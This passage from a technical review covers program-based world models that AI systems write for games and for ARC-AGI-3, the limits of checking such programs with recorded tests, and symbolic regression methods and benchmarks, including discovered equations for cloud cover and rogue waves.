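*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) extended WorldCoder's loop to this setting. The system keeps its knowledge in three forms. Notes in English hold guesses that are still too vague to program, such as the idea that grey might be a neutral colour. A table counts the outcomes of each action for each type of object. A Python program finds the objects in the picture and predicts the next state and when the player will win.

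After each action, the program turns the new picture into a list of objects and matches them with the objects in the previous picture. The system updates the table and the notes, and checks the program's prediction. When predictions fail, a language model rewrites the program until it reproduces the whole record. The rewrite can change what counts as an object. A planner then uses the program to search for a way to win. If it finds none, the agent runs an experiment on something still unexplained.

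The agent uses the table to decide where to experiment. Suppose the action "right" has moved the player six times and done nothing four times. Courtis and colleagues assume that the games involve no chance, so the mixed result must mean that the model is missing a distinction. The system tries out possible distinctions, such as whether there is a wall to the player's right. If that is the right one, all six moves fall into one group and all four failures into the other. The system scores the uncertainty of a group as 1 − s/(n + 1), where n is the number of observations and s is how often the most common result occurred. The mixed group scores 0.45, and the two new groups score 0.14 and 0.20. With more observations, the new groups' scores would fall towards zero, and the agent could experiment elsewhere.

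On the 25 public games, OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%. It completed 20 games with Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 with GPT-5.5. Comparing it only with a bare language model somewhat overstates its advantage, because four other systems that organise GPT-5.5's work in different ways scored between 22.2% and 63.7%.

When Courtis and colleagues removed the table from the version with Claude Opus 4.8, the score fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, and the number of completed games fell from 20 to 12. In nine games where the two versions reached different levels, the full system discovered 920 effects of actions on objects, and the reduced one discovered 449. Progress must explain some of that gap, because a player who reaches later levels has more to discover. But the reduced system's programs covered 96.4% of the effects it saw, so its main trouble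 was finding evidence. In one game it kept rearranging the same pieces in new ways while missing what the level required.

Random exploration did not make up for removing the table. In a shorter test with 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66%, the version without the table scored 53%, and a version that also sometimes explored objects at random scored 39%.

### Does it help to divide the code by object?

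PoE-World and OneLife both divide a world into small rules. A natural way to sort those rules is by object type, with one block of code for doors, another for players and so on. Courtis and colleagues tested this on a single game. They gave every version of the system the same recording of 757 actions, with different restrictions on how to organise the code, and measured how often the resulting programs predicted new transitions exactly. In a separate test, they changed which way the doors slide and counted how many lines of code each version rewrote.

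| Organisation of the code | Correct predictions on new transitions | Lines changed after the door rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, guided by the table | 83.9% | 5 |
| One large transition function | 73.2% | 314 |
| No restrictions and no table | 71.6% | not tested |
| Strictly by object type | 64.4% | 230 |

Code organised strictly by object type made the worst predictions. Courtis and colleagues explain that many effects involve several objects at once. When a player stands on a plate and a gate slides open, the rule involves all three objects, so it doesn't fit in the code for any one of them. The system also sometimes chose the wrong types early on, and those mistakes were hard to undo. The best programs kept a separate record for each object but computed interactions in shared code.

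The prediction test had only five runs of each version, and the strict version's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The ranking could easily change in another game. The advantage in repairs also mostly disappeared when a new level introduced new mechanics, because every version then needed changes to more than a hundred lines on average. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the calculation with four independent pieces, because dividing a program in the wrong places can make it harder to find if the world's rules depend on one another.

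### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores mean

Running OPINE-World with GPT-5.5 on 25 games cost $17,334, or about $693 per game. Courtis and colleagues, who built it, report that a competing system called NOOA reached 50.2% for $446 in total and was ahead of OPINE-World when both had only two hours, though they could not check how NOOA's cost had been calculated. They say they aimed to show the value of their exploration method, not to save money. Even so, $693 is a lot to spend on finding the rules of one small game if symbolic models are to be affordable.

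General models have also improved quickly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, people could solve all the games when it launched in March 2026, while leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified these results, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

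These figures are not directly comparable with OPINE-World's, which come from its own setup and the 25 public games, because ARC Prize may have used other games. Still, they suggest that a system with an explicit program can bring an older language model up to about the level of a much newer one, and that a high score does not require a system like OPINE-World, although a general model may work out similar rules in its own reasoning. Running OPINE-World with GPT-6.2 Astra, on games where that model makes mistakes by itself, would better show whether the explicit program still adds anything.

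Courtis and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic worlds with discrete states and actions. The method relies heavily on determinism, because in a world with chance, a mixed result in the table could come from a missing distinction or from luck, and the system can't tell which. They also point out that a program can fit everything recorded so far and still be wrong about objects nobody has touched.

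### A good program still needs a planner

After a system finds a program that models the world, it still has to search for actions that reach its goal. Reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes at least 100 actions with eight choices each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sequences, too many for any planner to try them all, even with a perfect model.

PoE-World's planner works at two levels. It first chooses which objects the player should touch in turn, such as a platform, a ladder and then the key, and then works out which buttons to press for each stage. TheoryCoder also uses high-level steps, which people had to write in the first version. In TheoryCoder-2, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write them, starting from a toy example in which the step "eat" requires that something is uneaten and makes it eaten. After learning a step for moving onto an object in one maze, the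 system reused it in another maze and in Sokoban.

A simple planner can fail even in a small world. Courtis and colleagues reran WorldCoder with a newer language model, GPT-6 Luna, on a grid world where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. WorldCoder used 24 hours of computing time without finding a plan. OPINE-World solved the task because its language model also writes a planner suited to each game. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, the planner treated each button as a rearrangement of tokens and searched over the arrangements instead of over pictures. Some of what looks like better world modelling may therefore be better planning, and a fair comparison between world models has to use the same planner.

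### Back to video games

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made that kind of comparison on four Atari games. It has a language model write one complete program for each game in a single pass, although Piriyakulkij and colleagues had argued that finding a single large program was intractable even for Atari. Mind-Studio picks out the recorded transitions in which something interesting happens, such as a collision or an object disappearing, and stores only what changed. This leaves room for many more examples in the language model's input.

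On Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio predicted the player's exact position after the chosen action 48.7% of the time, against 0.3% for PoE-World. The higher accuracy did not get the planner any further. The same language model chose the actions in each case, and it reached five of eight subgoals whether the predictions came from Mind-Studio, PoE-World or a language model that guessed the next state directly. When Dong and colleagues measured accuracy over all the actions the planner could have chosen, averaged over five planners, direct guessing did slightly better than Mind-Studio on this game (22% against 19%). This was mainly because it was good at predicting the outcome of actions that leave the player standing still.

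Mind-Studio's clearest success was in Assault, a shooting game, where its accuracy on the same measure was 91%, compared with 36% for PoE-World. A single program can evidently model some Atari games. It is less clear whether one program is better than many small ones, because Mind-Studio received information that PoE-World did not, and PoE-World ran without its own planner. Mind-Studio's programs are also deterministic, so they cannot predict enemies that reappear at random.

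Like PoE-World, Mind-Studio read its objects from the game's memory in these experiments. PlaySmith starts from screenshots instead. Ready-made neural networks suggest where the objects are, a language model that can read images accepts or rejects them, and the system trains a small detector on the accepted ones. In *From Watching to Playing*, Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested PlaySmith on eight browser games, including Flappy Bird and Asteroids.

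PlaySmith then has to separate what the player causes from what would happen anyway. It pairs each action with how far each object moved by the next frame. If an object's movements differ from one action to another, the player probably has some control over it; otherwise, it is probably moving by itself. The language model uses these records to write the transition program, and later a controller that tries out actions inside that program.

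Tong and colleagues used a scale on which random play scores 0 and a hand-built controller with access to the game's internal state scores 1. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the language model, PlaySmith averaged 0.299, while the same language model choosing moves directly from screenshots averaged 0.103. PlaySmith was also about fifteen times faster per step because it no longer called the language model during play. But the results were uneven. The best language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 0.706 but scored 0 in the game Happy Hop, and six of the eight language models made almost no progress in Flappy Bird.

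WorldCoder's household tasks involved a simulated robot, but the simulation supplied the names and properties of the objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point to newer robot systems that combine vision with programs describing the world at a high level, and suggest adding detailed models of motion like their own. Tong and colleagues mention D-World, which builds runnable copies of scenes containing robots. A real robot would also need detailed models of motion, and they would have to work when objects slip, bend and block each other from view.

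### What people and language models still supply

The most obvious help these systems get is with their object vocabulary. WorldCoder, TheoryCoder-2 and OneLife are given their objects, while PoE-World and Mind-Studio take them from the game's memory. OPINE-World works out its own objects, but from clean grids in which every cell has one of a few colours, which Tong and colleagues do not count as raw visual input. PlaySmith comes closest to ordinary vision, but it uses neural networks to see, so its readable program depends on an opaque detector. It is also given a written description of each game.

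Background information can matter a lot. Mind-Studio's language model gets a file with the object types, the legal actions, the game's conventions and the layout of the scene, including the coordinates of walls. When Dong and colleagues left the file out on Montezuma's Revenge, accuracy on new transitions fell from 46% to 24% with one language model and from 35% to 14% with another, but hardly changed with a third (31% to 30%). PoE-World had a different kind of help from its designers, who made ten modules for proposing rules, each for a particular aspect of the game, such as how objects move by themselves or what happens when they touch.

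The language model's prior knowledge is harder to measure. Montezuma's Revenge is famous, and the model's training data may include a lot about its ladders and skulls. When PoE-World writes a correct rule after a short demonstration, some of that rule may come from the training data. Prior knowledge is a legitimate advantage in the real world, where people also know a lot before they start. But it makes performance on well-known games a poor guide to performance on something nobody has written about. Sokoban with teleporters and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are better tests.

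The language model may be the closest thing here to a learning method that keeps improving with more data and computing power. PlaySmith's average score ranged from 0.220 to 0.706 depending on which language model wrote the programs, with the rest of the method unchanged. Each figure comes from a single attempt to build the programs for each game, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the range is wide. If that pattern holds, symbolic world models will improve as language models do, though the improvement will come from an opaque model, even if the programs it writes are readable.

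## Does accuracy on a small test show that the model is right?

OPINE-World accepts a program once it reproduces every recorded transition, and most systems that write world models as code rely on some version of this check. Passing the check shows that the program is right about the recorded transitions. How much it shows about other transitions depends on how many were recorded, how they were chosen, and which states the agent will reach when it uses the program.

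### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a rule applies in 1 of every 10,000 transitions, and a test draws 1,000 transitions at random. The chance that the rule applies in none of them is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, so a program that lacks only this rule would usually get a perfect score. The test would need about 30,000 transitions to have a 95% chance of including the rule at least once.

If a program passes n independent tests without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 tests, that is 0.3%. This follows because a program that is wrong in a share p of cases passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

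Transitions from the same game are not independent tests. If a rule comes up at most once per game, 1,000 transitions from ten games give only ten chances to see it.

The limit also assumes that the program was finished before the tests were drawn. If a language model kept repairing the program until it passed, the same tests are much weaker evidence, because there are so many possible programs that a wrong one could easily pass every test. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves a limit for this case, based on the program's length. The proof is for code that infers hidden information, but the argument also applies here. If a program is at most L bits long and passes all n tests, its error rate is below ((L + 1) × ln 2 + 3)/n with 95% confidence. For a program of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, 100,000 reused tests give a limit of about 5.5%. The same number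 of fresh tests would give 0.003%.

Errors compound over a plan. If a program is right 99.9% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it has about a 90% chance of predicting a 100-step plan without a mistake. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 99% accuracy per step for language models trained to predict the next state in structured text games. At that accuracy, the chance is about 37%.

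### From a rulebook to a player

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) tested programs for ten board and card games, including four invented for the paper so that a language model could not have seen them. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each game's rules in English and five recorded games of random play, then wrote a Python program to compute the legal moves, their effects, the score and whether the game had ended. Gemini then repaired the program in a loop like WorldCoder's, with up to 500 attempts.

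A planner called Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves. Before each move, it ran 1,000 simulations of possible continuations inside the program, running more simulations of the moves that had gone well so far.

Lehrach and colleagues checked the programs on 10,000 new transitions per game. In the five games where players can see everything, four programs scored 100% and the backgammon program scored 99.93%. In the five games with hidden information, four programs scored above 98%, but the gin rummy program scored only about 75% after using all its attempts. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that gin rummy's multi-stage scoring rules were too intricate to get right from a few examples.

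The planner matched or beat Gemini choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games. Many of these wins were forfeits, because the players did not get a list of legal moves. Gemini forfeited all 200 of its backgammon games and 189 of 200 in an invented chess variant. Connect Four is better evidence of skill, since the planner won all 200 games and only three were forfeits.

A more direct test is to have the programs play against the same planner using the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two as about equally good in the games without hidden information. But in their detailed results, the backgammon program lost 92% of games going first and 93% going second. If those figures are right, 99.93% accuracy was not enough for equal play, though something other than the transition errors could have caused the losses.

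A less accurate program can also play better. When Lehrach and colleagues withheld the hidden information during learning as well, the program for an invented card game, Hand of War, got worse at inferring that information. Yet its win rate against Gemini rose from 35% to 41% when it went first, and from 33% to 54% when it went second.

### A model that passes the test and loses

Aguilar Martín looked for programs that pass this kind of test and still play badly. The test replayed about 40 games of random moves, and a program passed only if it predicted every transition correctly.

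He first checked a tic-tac-toe program that had passed the test against all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 moves, and found no error that could affect play. In three larger games, programs that passed were almost always right in the positions a planner visited. Forty random games seem to be enough of a test when the game is small, the rulebook is complete and every rule comes up often.

Aguilar Martín then looked for a rule that random players rarely encounter but good players often do. In Connect Four, every rule that strongly affected the planner's results also decided at least 12% of random games. The chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues was more promising because random games usually end early, while skilled games often reach the limit of 100 moves by both players combined. In the original game, reaching the limit is a draw. He added a rule that the player with more pieces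 wins instead.

The new rule decided only 2.5% of random games, so 40 of them have about a 36% chance of never showing it. Skilled play reached the limit in 43% of games in one measurement and 27.5% in another. (The paper also states that the rule decides about half of skilled games, which seems too high given those figures.)

Aguilar Martín measured how much the rule matters by writing a version of the game without it and having a planner use that version against an opponent with the true rules. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner scored 0.404 over 2,400 games. Two planners with the true rules played almost evenly, at 0.495. The missing rule lowered the score by 0.091, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.065 to 0.117. A program like this was at least 98% accurate even on the positions its own planner visited, because so few of them involved the missing rule.

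The result also held when a language model wrote the programs. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from a rulebook that left out the new rule, and nine passed the test. The rule had never come up in the recorded games used to test those nine. It had come up for ten others, all of which failed, and the last program failed for another reason. The nine that passed scored 0.345, worse than the handwritten version, probably because they contained other mistakes. With the complete rulebook, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

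Aguilar Martín summarizes the risk in a formula:

expected loss = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here r is the share of random games that reveal the rule, and N the number of games in the test. With the figures above, a test of 40 games leaves an expected loss of 0.033, and a test of 200 games reduces it to 0.0005. If only 1 in 1,000 random games revealed the rule and missing it caused the same loss, a test of 200 games would still miss the rule 82% of the time.

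### Finding the error did not fix it

The language models Aguilar Martín tried did not add the rule, even after he gave them 54 real transitions that depended on it and up to 12 rounds of repair. Their programs reached 95.9% accuracy without it. Artificial positions gave worse results and reduced one larger model's program to 0.4% accuracy.

He then found that his error messages had been cutting off the correct answers, so the models may never have had a fair chance to find the rule. With the messages fixed, all 12 new programs still lacked the rule, although nine got almost everything else right. In a small trial, Claude Sonnet reviewed the mismatches and wrote that a draw at the limit "already matched the specification".

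This result seems to conflict with WorldCoder, which learned from experience that boxes block teleporters, and with OPINE-World, which learned games without any rulebook. Perhaps the models in Aguilar Martín's experiments relied more on a rulebook that looked complete than on the data. The experiments show that a system can keep receiving evidence of an error without correcting it. But they mostly used the GPT-5.4 family and one unusual rule, so they don't show that language models in general can't infer a missing rule, and newer models may do better.

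### Planners find the mistakes

A planner searches for the plan that its model rates best, so it tends to find places where the model is too optimistic. In the key-and-door world, suppose a program treats the wall cell at column 3, row 4 as open floor. It is still right in 196 of the 200 cases (98%). An agent at column 2, row 3 without the key needs 12 actions to fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal, but the program predicts that it can get there in five by walking through the wall. A planner looking for the shortest route will choose the route through the wall every time.

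If a program wrongly predicts that a good route is blocked, the planner avoids that route and never discovers the mistake. A mistake that makes a bad route look good produces a failure when the planner tries the route, and a system like WorldCoder can use that failure as a counterexample. Learning from failures is fine in a game the agent can restart, but not when the first failure is a car crash.

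In the chess variant, a planner without the new rule treats reaching the move limit with fewer pieces as a draw. In a losing position, it may therefore head for the limit expecting a draw, and lose. Aguilar Martín proves that the loss from a faulty program cannot exceed the chance that the planner consults the faulty part at least once during a game. But a search examines thousands of imaginary positions, so this chance can be much higher than the error rate on recorded transitions.

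He also built a game called Beacon to show how extreme the problem can get. Each player has a secret type and must make eight safe moves, which depend on that type, before guessing the opponent's type. The moves reveal the type, so a player with a correct model always guesses right. When both players move at random, they both survive to the guess in only 1 of 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín wrote a model that was wrong about the opponent's type only at that point. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but a player using it lost all 1,200 games.

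Replacing just one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner using the true rules was enough for the test to reveal four errors. For a real system, the equivalent is to test the model in the situations its planner steers toward. Dong and colleagues do something similar for Mind-Studio by measuring accuracy separately on fixed recorded states and on states visited during planning.

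If the program has no errors, the planner has none to exploit. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner looked three steps ahead using a program that matched its small environment exactly. It scored 7.5, the same as when it planned with the real environment, while a simple rule of thumb scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. Planning with next states predicted by a language model scored 0.0, so a bad model can be worse than none. The comparison with the exact program is somewhat unfair, because the language model was so slow that the planner could look only two steps ahead, and the system treated any unreadable reply as "nothing happens".

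### Questions about a changed world

Another way to test a world model is to ask about situations unlike those in which the agent learned it. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose such a test, WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. An agent first explores an environment with no goal, reward or time limit, and can restart the environment at any time. It then has to complete a task in a modified version.

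They applied the procedure to 43 grid worlds, a collection they call AutumnBench. The worlds include simple games and simulations of things like plant growth, and 17 of them involve chance. Each has three tasks:

- In the prediction task, the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the correct final picture from six options.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes partway through, and the agent has to report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
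- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without restarting.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models. The human score was 90.2%, while the best of the five models, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9%.

About 20 people tried each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score rather than the average to represent a person who was making an effort. Each AI model had one attempt. The planning scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent pressing buttons at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on prediction, where guessing would give about 17%, and 19.8% on change detection.

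Better models have appeared since, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026, so 39.9% is probably out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

The way people explored may still be informative. They restarted every world at least once and often then repeated much the same actions, as someone would to check a guess. Claude 4 Sonnet did not restart 31 of the 43 worlds at all. The models also tended to keep the rules they had inferred during exploration, even when they detected that the test contradicted those rules. Warrier and colleagues note that they have not shown that restarting improves scores.

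These AI models answered directly, without having to write a program, so the results do not measure how well symbolic models do. WorldTest could be used to test symbolic models because it scores only what the agent does, but the score would also depend on how well the agent uses its model. When Warrier and colleagues gave the true program for every world to a simple agent that planned at most ten steps ahead, the agent still did much worse than people on all three tasks.

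### Can a reader find the missing rule?

A readable model lets people find errors that the tests never reach. A reader can search a program for the line that decides what happens at the move limit, but nobody can find that part of a neural network by looking through its numbers. Aguilar Martín looked for this line to determine whether each program had learned the new rule.

But he knew which rule to look for. Another reader would find a line that declares a draw after 100 moves, which looks like an ordinary rule. Comparing the code with a complete rulebook would reveal the mistake, but if one were available, the language model could have used it in the first place.

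Reading the model can still help by suggesting what to test. Someone who sees the line about draws might wonder whether it also applies when one player has more pieces. They could find out in one try by setting up that position in the real game, whereas random play would produce a revealing case only about once in 40 games. This works well when the real environment is a simulator, but it is much harder in a hospital.

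None of these experiments tested whether readers find missing rules. Researchers could test this directly by removing one rule from each of several working programs. One group of people would get the code, and another would get only a tool for querying the programs' predictions. The researchers would then compare how many missing rules each group found in the same time.

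## Have readable equations predicted complex physical systems?

Readable equations have predicted several complex physical systems well. The largest example is physics-based weather forecasting, which uses equations that people worked out over many decades. Computers have also found useful equations in data, including one for cloud cover and one for rogue waves. These equations are much smaller than those used in weather forecasting, and people made many of the choices that led to them.

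### How a computer searches for an equation

Symbolic regression is a search for a formula that fits a table of measurements. A typical search has six steps:

1. A person chooses the building blocks, such as the measured variables, addition, multiplication and sine.
2. The computer combines them at random into a starting set of candidate formulas.
3. It fits the constants in each candidate. For y = a × sin(bx), it looks for the values of a and b that give the smallest error.
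4. It scores each candidate on error and length. Length is often the number of variables, constants and operations.
5. It keeps the better candidates and alters them, for example by changing a plus to a times or by swapping parts of two formulas. Then it goes back to step 3.
6. At the end it lists the most accurate formula it found at each length, and a person or a fixed rule picks one.

A language model can replace the random changes. *L2G-SR* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model analyzes a formula's errors and suggests four revisions, and another writes them out. Ordinary software then fits the constants and simplifies the results.

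Suppose a physicist measures the force that pulls a pendulum back towards its lowest point, at angles up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). In suitable units, the true formula is sin x. The search might list these three candidates:

| Formula | Length | Force at 0.5 radians | Force at 3 radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.500 | 3.00 |
| sin x | 2 | 0.479 | 0.14 |
| x − x³/6 | 7 | 0.479 | −1.50 |

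The formula x is 4% too high at 0.5 radians, so measurements accurate to 1% would rule it out. They could not distinguish sin x from x − x³/6, which differ by only 0.05% at that angle. The search would select sin x because it is shorter. That choice matters at 3 radians, when the pendulum is almost upright, because x − x³/6 predicts a strong force in the wrong direction.

This only works if the physicist included sine among the building blocks. Otherwise the search would probably return x − x³/6 or something like it, with an excellent score. Favoring shorter equations can also lead to the wrong one. If the measurements had stopped at 0.1 radians, the search would have chosen x, which is within 0.2% of the truth over that range.

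### The search is hard in the worst case

Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that no method can always find the best formula quickly unless every problem in the large class NP can also be solved quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and nobody has found a way to solve every NP problem that fast.

The proof starts from the problem of whether you can make an exact amount from coins of certain values, using as many of each as you like. With coins worth 6, 10 and 15, for example, you can make 31 but not 29. Computer scientists already knew that this problem is as hard as any in NP when there are many different coin values and the values are large.

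Virgolin and Pissis turn the coins into a data table with a single row. The inputs are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 15, the output is 31, and the only operation is addition. Every possible formula is then a sum of coin values, and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits perfectly. If the output were 29, no formula would fit. A method that always found the best formula would therefore always determine whether the coins can make a given total. Allowing constants does not make the problem easier, because a second row of zeros forces any added constant to be zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) offers another proof, meant to cover more complicated expressions such as sin(x² + 2x³).

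The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because scientists don't fit laws of nature to one row of data and may be happy with a good formula that isn't the best possible one. The proof does explain why practical methods either lack guarantees or search only a small set of formulas.

### Can current methods find the right equation?

The best-known benchmark, SRBench, has 130 problems with a known formula and 122 with only data, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). The known formulas come from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and a collection of differential equations. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) nearly doubled the number of methods in the comparison and found that none was best on every dataset. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that many of the best methods fit constants in a separate step.

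A high rank on SRBench doesn't show that a method finds true equations. *ERBench* (2026) notes that the latest version of SRBench ranks methods by predictive accuracy, and that fair comparison became impossible once the test problems were public. The problem is worse for methods that use language models, because their training data probably contains Feynman's equations many times.

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent language models from simply recalling known equations. It disguises 111 physics equations by swapping an input with the output. For example, Newton's law of gravity normally gives the force between two masses, but a disguised version could give the distance, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). It makes another 128 by adding invented terms to familiar equations. A chemical reaction rate might include kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration and k and β are constants.

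The best method found the right form, ignoring the values of constants, for 31.5% of the disguised equations. On the invented equations, the best result in any field was 28.1%, in materials science, and in chemistry no method got above 11.1%. Shojaee and colleagues also found that methods did much worse on disguised equations than on original Feynman equations of the same length, even very short ones. Some of that drop is by design, because the researchers had removed any disguised problem that a language model could solve without seeing data.

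Good predictions were much easier to get than correct equations. The table shows results for two methods that used the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. LLM-SR has the language model write and revise formulas as short programs. L2G-SR is the newer system with two language-model roles.

| Problems | LLM-SR: right form | LLM-SR: all predictions within 10% | L2G-SR: all predictions within 1% |
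|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised physics | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Chemistry, invented terms | 8% | 67% | 85% |
| Biology, invented terms | 25% | 58% | 68% |
| Physics, invented terms | 7% | 34% | 89% |
| Materials, invented terms | 4% | 88% | 100% |

The L2G-SR column slightly overstates accuracy because it leaves out the worst 5% of predictions for each equation. Even so, the improvement between 2025 and October 2026 is large. Much of it seems to come from a neural network that uses the data to estimate how close a candidate's structure is to the unknown equation's. When Huang and colleagues replaced this estimate with ordinary error on the physics problems, the share within 1% fell from 89% to 74%.

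In one of those problems, the system chose to revise a formula with about 20 times the error of another candidate, because the network rated its structure as closer to that of the correct formula. The revised formula fitted almost perfectly. A search that keeps only changes that reduce error could easily have missed it, just as a learner that builds the door rule in stages never finds that rule in the grid world.

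L2G-SR's results show how close its equations are in structure to the correct ones, but not how many are exactly right. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) counted these using GPT-5 as the judge, and reported that the methods it compared each found the right form in less than 10% of problems. Shojaee and colleagues got higher figures with GPT-4o as the judge, so the difference may partly reflect stricter judging by GPT-5.

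Larger language models do better, but the same gap remains. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. In one test, 14 language models had to find a formula for real scientific data, and a score of 50 meant matching the best published formula. GPT-6 scored highest, at 51.3, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.9. Matching scientists' published formulas is impressive, although some of those formulas may have been in the training data.

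In a second test, the models ran simulated experiments to find an altered version of each published law. This test measures the drop from familiar to unfamiliar equations more clearly. The models recovered the published part 92% of the time for the 11 laws that all of them could recite from memory, and 61% of the time for the 46 that none could. On average, they recovered the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they knew the original, though GPT-6 did so 42% of the time. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models found the published part but none found the complete altered law.

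How well a formula fitted the data was also a poor guide to whether it made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem fitted the data differently, the better-fitting formula was the more scientifically valid one only 54% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. One well-fitting formula in nuclear physics included a resonance peak that does not exist.

### An equation for cloud cover

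Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are typically 50 to 100 km wide. Most clouds are much smaller, so a model has to use averages for each cell, such as its humidity, to estimate what fraction of the cell they cover. Such approximations are called parameterizations. Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so errors in these estimates affect the whole simulated climate.

In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for a better formula for cloud cover using output from a detailed simulation with cells about 2.5 km wide, which they averaged over 80 km cells. The correct answers therefore came from another physics-based model rather than from observations.

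The researchers chose 24 possible inputs. Neural networks then ranked them by adding whichever one helped most at each stage. The top five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature, and how fast humidity changes with height. Two symbolic regression programs, PySR and GP-GOMEA, then produced about 600 equations from these inputs. The researchers kept those that were accurate, readable and consistent with most of seven physical rules, one of which was that more humidity should never mean less cloud. They then picked an equation with 11 adjustable constants, which adds three parts:

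cloud fraction = (humidity and temperature part) + (vertical humidity part) − 1 / (w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

Here w and i are milligrams of cloud water and cloud ice per kilogram of air. At average humidity and temperature, the first part is 0.44. If humidity does not change with height, the second part is 0. With 11.6 mg of cloud water and no ice, the last part subtracts 0.09, which leaves 35% cloud cover. With only 0.1 mg of water, it subtracts 0.87, and the model sets the negative result to zero. A reader can see that the last part removes clouds from air that contains almost no water droplets or ice.

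The equation's typical error was about 10 percentage points of cloud cover (mean squared error 104), compared with 5.5 points (mean squared error 30.5) for a neural network with all 24 inputs. The equation left about 6% of the variation unexplained, compared with 3.8% for a network with the same five inputs. So roughly half of the lost accuracy came from using fewer inputs, and the rest from using a short formula.

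The equation's readability helped the researchers find and fix an error. By calculating its slope, they found that in some dry conditions it predicted more cloud as humidity fell. They corrected this by putting a lower limit on the humidity value, which affected about 1% of cases and did not reduce accuracy. The large neural network made the same kind of error at humidities above 95%, and the researchers saw no similarly simple way to fix it.

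The equation also needed less data to adapt. The researchers applied their models to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. None did well before retuning. After retuning on a single column of air at one moment, the equation had a median error of 148, compared with 200 for the best neural networks. With a year of samples from one column, the better networks had lower errors than the equation.

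A formula can predict stored data well and still cause problems inside a climate model, where its errors affect the next time step. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, therefore put the equation into the atmosphere model ICON. At first, the simulated radiation differed substantially from observations. An automatic procedure then adjusted 24 constants, starting with two-day simulations and gradually extending them to a full year.

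In a 20-year simulation, the tuned model's global error in cloud cover was 15% lower than that of the old model, which had also been tuned automatically. Over the Southern Ocean, the error fell by 76%. The error grew in some places, including Canada and Greenland, where the old model already had too much cloud. When the researchers made the sea surface 4°C warmer, clouds changed in physically plausible ways, although there are no observations of such conditions to check this against. They did not run a neural network version of the cloud formula in ICON, so the experiment shows an improvement only over the older formula.

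### An equation for rogue waves

A rogue wave is more than twice the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model* (Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum, 2023) used records of 1.4 billion waves from 158 buoys, grouped into 12.9 million samples containing over 100,000 rogue waves.

People did a lot of the work here as well. The researchers used existing theory to draw a diagram of what causes rogue waves and chose candidate inputs from it. They then trained 24 small neural networks on different sets of inputs. The more accurate a network was, the more its predictions tended to change when the researchers retrained it on particular conditions, such as winter or shallow water. They chose a network with five inputs as the best compromise between accuracy and consistency.

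PySR then searched for a formula that imitated this network's output. The researchers picked the final formula by hand, and required it to use all five inputs and to include wave steepness at least twice:

P = exp(−12 + 3.8r − ½ ln σ + 66s² − √s − 0.23s/(db))

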